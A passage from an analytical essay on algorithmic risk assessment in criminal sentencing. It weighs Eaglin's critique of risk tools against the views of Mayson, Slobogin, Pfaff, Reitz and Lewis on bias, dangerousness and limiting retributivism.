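Skewed records affect the predictors too. Mayson once worked as a public defender in New Orleans, where, she writes, you could learn little about a black man from three past arrests except that he lived there. Three arrests of a white man were unusual and suggested a real problem. A tool that ignores race would give both men the same points and so overstate the black man's risk relative to the white man's. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission found that past arrests had different predictive value for different racial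 groups. It switched to past convictions even though this made its tool less accurate, so it evidently did not base every decision on technical formalism.

### "Compared to what?"

Defenders of the tools can reply that judges without a score still predict, and may do it worse. Mayson challenges most critics by arguing that any prediction, whether by a person or a formula, uses the past as a guide to the future, so in a racially unequal society it will carry the inequality forward. A judge who reads a long criminal record and expects more crime is doing what the tool does, but nobody can inspect the judge's reasoning. In *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, Eaglin had attributed the higher scores of disadvantaged defendants, especially black men, to developers' choices. Mayson doubts that better choices can remove the disparity if the predicted event happens more often to black people.

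There is evidence that human judgement is biased. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* found significant racial bias in court data from Miami and Philadelphia that statistical generalisation about groups could not fully explain. That study covers bail setting before trial, so it does not show how judges behave at sentencing. Mayson also cites a 2016 review that found structured assessments more accurate than unstructured ones, but she concedes that the evidence is not conclusive. In one experiment, untrained people predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS.

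Eaglin replies that asking "compared to what" is itself part of the standard narrative. She says she does not prefer inaccurate tools, but she objects that the question usually allows only two answers, the tool or the unaided judge. She mentions that commissions could instead write guidelines in words that describe what makes an offender more or less culpable, as Alschuler has long proposed. Or judges could begin from the purpose of the sentence, an idea she takes from the law professor Jelani Jefferson Exum. A judge who sentences for desert need not predict anything, so Mayson's argument about prediction would not apply.

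This is a good reply, but it answers the question without showing that the question is illegitimate. Anyone who recommends descriptive guidelines still has to show that they would treat defendants better than a risk tool would, and Eaglin does not make that comparison. Descriptive guidelines leave room for judgement, which biased judges could exploit.

The reply also puts her thesis at risk, because if every finding in favour of a tool counts as a symptom of the standard narrative, no finding could count against her. She comes close to this position when she writes that the tools will change society whether or not they change sentences. Still, researchers could test her claim about language. If guidelines narrowed the idea of racial justice, lawyers and legislators in states that adopted grids should have talked less about structural inequality afterwards than those in other states did.

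Some evidence already suggests otherwise. Mayson describes a campaign in Pennsylvania against the state's proposed sentencing tool, whose opponents called it "rooted in the racial disparities" of the justice system and said that no algorithm should ever decide a person's fate. They plainly had the words to object to both the tool's accuracy and its use. They delayed the tool, although the commission published another proposal in July 2019.

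Mayson prefers to keep prediction and change the response, so that a high risk score would normally lead to help. Her main example is a federal court programme in Philadelphia, where she once volunteered, that helps people at medium to high risk of violent crime with housing, work and treatment. By the programme's own count, 15 per cent of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, against 35.8 per cent of similar people outside it. People who join may be more motivated than those who don't, so the programme may not have caused the whole difference. The programme also sanctions participants who break its conditions, so Eaglin's worry about neorehabilitation, that help from a criminal court can become another form of supervision, would apply here.

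### From dangerousness to recidivism risk

Eaglin's third concept is dangerousness, the threat of actual harm, which she thinks people now confuse with the chance of any rearrest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool labels 1,000 people high risk. Police rearrest 600 of them within three years, 90 for violence and 510 for other offences, such as shoplifting or drug possession. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean "dangerous" and imprisons all 1,000 to prevent violence would confine 910 people whom police would not have arrested for a violent crime.

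The American Law Institute's endorsement of risk tools, which Eaglin quotes for another purpose, shows how easily recidivism risk is treated as danger. The Institute argues that diverting low-risk offenders will save prison space for "the most dangerous offenders", which follows only if the people who score high are the dangerous ones.

One of Eaglin's three explanations for the merger is the habit of thinking of criminal justice as a closed system. Administrators who think this way take the cases in their records as given and leave out the decisions that produced those records, such as a prosecutor's choice between a serious and a minor charge for the same conduct. Developers who use these data count any return to the system as a failure, whatever caused it.

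Another is a change in research. In the 1970s and early 1980s, courts and social scientists lost confidence in psychiatrists' judgments about who was dangerous. The psychologist John Monahan reported in 1981 that such predictions were often wrong. He, Henry Steadman and others then began to study risk, which comes in degrees. This approach reflected uncertainty better, but it removed the category of people who are not dangerous, because everyone has some risk of committing a crime.

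Politicians and the media publicised terrible crimes by released prisoners, especially those of Willie Horton, who became an issue in the 1988 presidential election. The public came to fear that anyone who broke the law might do something much worse. Meanwhile, police were making more arrests for minor offences, and unpaid court debts and broken supervision rules brought people back before judges. More people could therefore return to the system without posing any more danger.

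These explanations are plausible, but they cover two separate changes. Researchers replaced a yes-or-no judgement with a probability, and developers began predicting any arrest instead of violence. Neither change requires the other, since a tool can estimate the probability of a violent crime. Eaglin's criticism applies mainly to the second change, which developers probably made largely for convenience. Arrests of all kinds are common and easy to count, so developers have more data. Eaglin admits that sentencing guidelines alone cannot explain the preoccupation with recidivism, because many states never adopted them. Some tools also still distinguish violence from other reoffending. Eric Loomis's judge, for example, received one COMPAS score for general reoffending and another for violent reoffending.

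### Predicting only violent crime

Mayson has argued for tools that count only violence, which might avoid the problem of counting every arrest, but she sees several difficulties with them. Legislators would have to decide whether violence includes burglary, a bar fight or drunk driving, and why a large financial fraud should count for less. Arrests for violence may also be skewed, because police sometimes arrest the wrong person and many violent crimes never lead to an arrest. If white communities report domestic violence less often, for example, the records will understate it there.

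Violent crime is also hard to predict because it is uncommon. Suppose a tool for predicting violence assesses the same 1,000 people. It flags 70 per cent of the 90 whom police will arrest for violence and clears 80 per cent of the other 910. It will flag 63 people rightly and 182 wrongly, so only about a quarter of those flagged will be arrested for a violent crime. Pennsylvania's commission encountered this problem with real data and concluded that it could not predict violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores.

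A tool that predicted only violence would still be an improvement in one respect, because a judge could no longer mistake a likely shoplifter for a likely attacker. It would restore most of what Eaglin says the word "dangerous" has lost, which is the distinction between causing harm and merely being rearrested. The judge would still have to decide whether a one-in-four chance of violence is enough to justify keeping someone in prison.

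## What the argument means for sentencing theory, and how scholars received it

Eaglin's larger argument starts from the three changes of meaning. She holds that sentencing technologies changed the concepts, and that the changed concepts now maintain support for the tools while hiding what sustains mass incarceration, such as growing surveillance of poor neighbourhoods and unequal policing. She then argues that people who have lost the older meanings cannot object effectively, because without words for the problem "society is helpless to resist". She concludes that lawmakers should resist the tools, however accurate they become and despite their appeal to both parties.

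Eaglin states the first premise in a weaker and a stronger form. In her introduction and conclusion, she says that the concepts changed "through and alongside" technology, which could be true even if something else, such as the politics of crime, drove both. Elsewhere she says that earlier technologies "catalyzed" the changes. Her argument needs something close to this stronger claim. If the concepts and the tools merely changed over the same years, a state would not preserve the concepts' meanings by refusing a new tool, because whatever changed those meanings would go on changing them. It would be enough, though, for the tools to have made the new meanings last.

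Eaglin's premise about lost words also varies in strength. Early in the article she says only that the language for addressing mass incarceration "is more limited". On this weaker reading, people can still object in the older terms but have trouble persuading those who decide. This is easier to defend than a claim of helplessness, because Eaglin herself, campaigners in Pennsylvania and judges in Wisconsin all found words for their objections. She also believes that history can recover the older meanings, which is why she wants historians and other humanities scholars to join a debate that statisticians dominate.

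### Do risk scores change how people decide?

If technology reshapes ideas about punishment, risk scores should have some effect on the decisions of people who see them. Eaglin cites an experiment, reported by Sonja Starr, in which students punished the same offence more harshly when the defendant had a higher score. Eaglin also mentions a Wisconsin judge who later reduced a sentence after reflecting that the score had increased it. That case supports her view that scores influence sentencing, but it also shows that a judge can notice the influence and correct for it.

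In *Preventive Justice*, the Vanderbilt law professor Slobogin (2021), who defends the tools, draws on a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen. Their participants predicted less accurately than the tool even when they could see its predictions. They also reacted strongly to conspicuous facts such as earlier convictions, in effect counting them twice, because the score already included them. This might mean that a score encourages people to dwell on risk, though people who dislike repeat offenders would react the same way without one.

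Officials often ignore scores, especially when the scores favour release. In a study of pretrial decisions that Slobogin cites, judges agreed with 84 per cent of a tool's recommendations to detain but only 47 per cent of its recommendations to release. He also cites several studies in which probation officers and other professionals made predictions worse by adjusting the scores, usually upwards. His explanation is that a released person who commits a crime causes a scandal, whereas nobody discovers that a prisoner would have behaved well outside. Fear of blame explains this pattern at least as well as a change in the meaning of danger does. The Virginia judges' leniency to young defendants with high scores is also a difficulty for Eaglin's argument.

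Eaglin could reply that her thesis concerns ideas a whole society has absorbed over decades. A judge may distrust a particular score, as did one in Virginia who told researchers "I don't do voodoo", and still assume that rehabilitation means lower risk. This reply is fair, but it means that experiments on single decisions, including the one Starr reported, cannot do much to support her thesis. A closer test would have people sentence with scores for some time, then take the scores away and see whether they still treated defendants mainly as risks.

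### Incapacitation within the limits of desert

Eaglin's main conclusion about punishment theory is that the United States has not changed course. Many scholars describe the period after the 1970s as a return to retribution. She thinks incapacitation dominated in practice, and that after almost forty years risk tools continue it with new rhetoric and methods. If she is right, nobody can judge a sentencing system by the purposes its officials announce. She sees a similar problem in law professor Alice Ristroph's account of theories of war, which changed once people recognised that justifications for war were no longer limiting it. Eaglin asks whether theories of punishment now need a similar revision.

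Under limiting retributivism, which Norval Morris set out in *The Future of Imprisonment* (1974), desert sets the range of permissible sentences and other aims determine the point within it. The state should also punish no more severely than its purposes require. Suppose the young burglar deserves between 6 and 24 months (the figures are again invented). A judge might give him 24 because his score is high, and give 6 to a man with a low score who committed the same burglary. But the judge could not impose five years, as someone concerned only with incapacitation might.

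Supporters of risk-based sentencing rely on this theory, but Lewis (2022) argues in *Risk-Based Sentencing and the Principles of Punishment* that it does not support them. The American Law Institute adopted the theory in its model code. According to the passage Lewis quotes, no aim of reducing crime can justify a sentence outside the range proportionate to the gravity of the offence, the harm to the victim and the offender's blameworthiness. Section 6B.09 of the draft the Institute approved in 2017 brings risk tools into this scheme. Its commentary expresses caution about using high scores to lengthen prison terms and favours using low scores to keep people out of prison. But it also says that a system that ignores reasonably accurate predictions "knowingly permits victimizations" that longer confinement could have prevented.

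Eaglin is right that incapacitation continues here, but the code does not disguise it as rehabilitation, since the commentary refers openly to confining people to prevent crime. She also discusses the risk provision largely apart from the rest of the code, which is in many ways lenient. Reitz and Klingele (2019), in *Workable Limits on Mass Punishment*, point out that the code greatly restricts when crime prevention and similar aims can justify imprisonment and would abolish all mandatory prison terms.

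The desert limits give less protection the further apart they are. In 1980, Minnesota adopted guidelines based on Morris's theory. According to Slobogin, their ranges span about 20 months for the less serious felonies and about 120 months for the more serious ones. If a state set terms within the widest of these ranges based on risk alone, two people who deserved the same punishment could serve sentences that differed by ten years.

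The limits may also be less independent of risk than the theory assumes. Sentencing grids usually raise the range for defendants with a record, and a record can indicate either greater blame or greater risk. Suppose the burglar's two earlier thefts raise his range to 12 to 36 months, and a tool then puts him near the top because of the same thefts. The thefts would have raised both his assessed risk and the upper limit that was supposed to restrict the effect of risk on his sentence. Eaglin does not make this objection to the model code, but it follows from her account of why commissions chose criminal history.

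### *Graham*, North Carolina and automated judging

Eaglin looks for examples of officials who have already resisted the logic of incapacitation. Her legal example is *Graham v. Florida* (2010), in which the US Supreme Court banned life sentences without parole for juveniles whose crimes did not involve killing. The majority discussed risk and dangerousness but wrote that incapacitation "cannot override all other considerations". She hopes lawyers can build on this when they challenge risk tools.

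The precedent is narrow because the Court set an outer limit on only one very severe punishment for one group of offenders. A judge who uses a score to choose four years over two has not let incapacitation override all other considerations. *Graham* may be more useful on age. The Court regarded young offenders as less blameworthy and more capable of change, while risk tools usually count youth against them. According to Slobogin, Virginia's fraud worksheet adds 22 points if the offender is under 21 and recommends prison for totals above 30. A defence lawyer could argue that the state is using youth to justify prison when it is a reason for leniency.

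Her other example is North Carolina, whose sentencing commission considered a risk tool and decided against it. Eaglin praises the commission for asking which risk factors fit the state's sentencing policy, and for implicitly pushing lawmakers to find another way to reform criminal justice. But she also reports that the commission thought a tool unnecessary because it already profiled offenders by their criminal history. That reason is compatible with the standard narrative, since a commission that already has one predictor may see no need for another. The decision shows that a state can refuse a tool, but it is weak evidence of resistance to prediction.

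Eaglin also fears that risk tools will erode judges' skill, or make it seem less valuable, bringing computerized sentencing closer. She cites the law professor Albert Alschuler's observation that a sentencing grid already makes it easy to assign sentences "without thinking about the cases". She admits that scholars, herself included, still have to explain exactly why automated sentencing is wrong. One possible reason is that a person who sentences another should have to consider that person and answer for the decision. This objection would hold even if the computer chose the same sentence as a careful judge.

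### Reformers who accept the tools

Few scholars appear to have replied directly to Eaglin's article. Much of the relevant debate consists of positions she was answering and later work on related questions.

John Pfaff, in *Locked In* (2017), accepted that risk tools include factors that correlate with race and gender in "deeply problematic ways". He still recommended them because they offer a political advantage in a system where officials face little accountability for imprisoning too many people. Kevin Reitz, in a 2017 article, wanted states to "domesticate" the tools and use them to encourage leniency. He also criticised opponents who condemned risk prediction without acknowledging its long history in sentencing.

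Eaglin answers that both treat the tools' harms as small or at least manageable, and so leave out the harm to everyone's ideas of justice. She adds that agreement between the parties should not reassure us, because the historians she relies on trace mass incarceration to matters on which liberals and conservatives agreed. Eaglin identifies a harm that Pfaff and Reitz had neglected, but she does not weigh it against the tools' benefits. If a tool would free a low-risk prisoner a year early, it is hard to justify keeping that person in prison to protect the way other people talk about punishment. Her case is much stronger where the promised releases do not happen, as in Virginia, because then there is little benefit to outweigh the harm.

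Slobogin thinks the releases have fallen short because officials are free to ignore the scores. Under his proposal, which he calls preventive justice, legislatures would set broad sentencing ranges based on what offenders deserve. Expert parole boards would then have to release prisoners at the end of the minimum term unless a tool showed a high risk of violent crime. A board could depart from the result only in unusual cases, such as when a prisoner had since become disabled. He expects large reductions in imprisonment, partly because a federal tool initially classed 48 per cent of a sample of prisoners as low or minimum risk.

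He defends the tools against three charges of injustice: that they worsen racial and other bias, that they punish people for characteristics unrelated to blame, and that they deny defendants individual treatment. Eaglin makes a different charge, that the tools change the concepts people use to judge the tools themselves. Some of his wording gives her some support. He says binding scores would help officials resist the urge to confine people, because the officials "must obey the objective facts", which is close to what she means by technical formalism. He also says his parole boards would pursue incapacitation, individual deterrence and rehabilitation together, as measured by risk tools. The federal parole board had likewise used a risk figure as a measure of rehabilitation.

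The same language appears in a summary of his later book, *Rehabilitating Criminal Justice*. Vanderbilt Law School's *Can Preventive Justice Reduce the U.S. Incarceration Rate?* describes the system of half a century ago as a form of prevention focused on "risk assessment and risk management", which often took the form of rehabilitation. This is a very clear example of Eaglin's point that people describe the older ideal in the vocabulary of the newer one. But public safety was always among the aims of rehabilitation, so the description is more one-sided than false.

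Slobogin, though, is a committed supporter of prediction who still distinguishes dangerousness from the chance of rearrest, a distinction that Eaglin says has disappeared. He argues that the law should specify the outcome a tool predicts, its probability, the period the prediction covers, and what would happen without confinement. Under his scheme, only a high risk of violence could keep someone in prison beyond the minimum, so a person likely only to shoplift would be released.

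His proposal brings automated judging closer because it leaves boards little room to disagree with a score. It would also need legislatures to keep the rule favorable to release, which Louisiana's legislature did not do when it made scores binding.

Before Eaglin, Cecelia Klingele had also worried that the word "rehabilitation" deflects criticism. She warned in 2015 that its humane associations gave risk tools "a dangerous veneer". She and Reitz later wrote favourably about the model code, which includes the tools, so a scholar can share part of Eaglin's concern without rejecting such a reform.

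### Lewis's objection from disadvantage

Lewis opposes risk-based sentencing as firmly as Eaglin does, but he does not think the existing objections are enough to defeat it. He includes one headed "Distorting Theories of Punishment" among those he calls inconclusive, and says these need further development before they can overturn the case for the practice.

One gap in Eaglin's version is that it doesn't account for concepts changing for the better, as when researchers replaced the label "dangerous" with a probability. Someone might welcome the narrower meaning of rehabilitation because it let the public check whether programmes worked. To call a change a distortion, Eaglin has to show that the older meaning was worth keeping. She does this fairly well for racial justice, where the narrower meaning leaves out real inequality. For rehabilitation, she relies more on the reader's sympathy with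 the older ideal.

Lewis's own argument begins by granting his opponents a great deal. He assumes that limiting retributivism is the right theory, that the tools give reliable information about each offender, and that states will use them only to shorten sentences. He then reasons that:

1. Nobody can know exactly how much punishment an offender deserves, which is why the theory speaks of a range.
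2. The same uncertainty means that existing guidelines may set punishments above what offenders deserve.
3. Punishing someone too much is worse than punishing too little, so judges should lean towards leniency.
4. Social and economic disadvantage reduces an offender's liability to punishment for most crimes.
5. Officials should therefore give sentence reductions first to the most disadvantaged, who also tend to have the highest risk of reoffending.

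Suppose two men each face 18 months for the same kind of burglary, and the state can take six months off only one sentence. The first man has a steady job and a family to return to, while the second grew up in poverty and has neither. Sentencing based on a risk tool would favour giving the reduction to the first man. Lewis would give it to the second, because 18 months is more likely to exceed what he deserves.

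The fourth step is the most disputable, since many people who grow up poor never commit burglary, and some would resent the suggestion that poverty excuses it. Releasing people who are more likely to reoffend could also endanger the public. Lewis replies that the usual estimates of how much crime prison prevents leave out crimes committed inside prison, others taking imprisoned offenders' places on the street, and the damage that concentrated imprisonment does to poor neighbourhoods. These omissions make the benefit of confinement uncertain, but they do not show that his policy would be safe.

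Lewis's objection applies to any prediction that relies on signs of social and economic status, whether it comes from a statistical tool, a psychologist or a judge. He would still object if a state abandoned its tool but let judges impose longer terms on the unemployed because they seemed likely to reoffend. Technology plays a much larger role in Eaglin's argument. Lewis's argument also counts against her claim about lost language, because he criticizes risk-based sentencing in terms of desert, blame and disadvantage, and does so within the theory that its supporters use to defend it.
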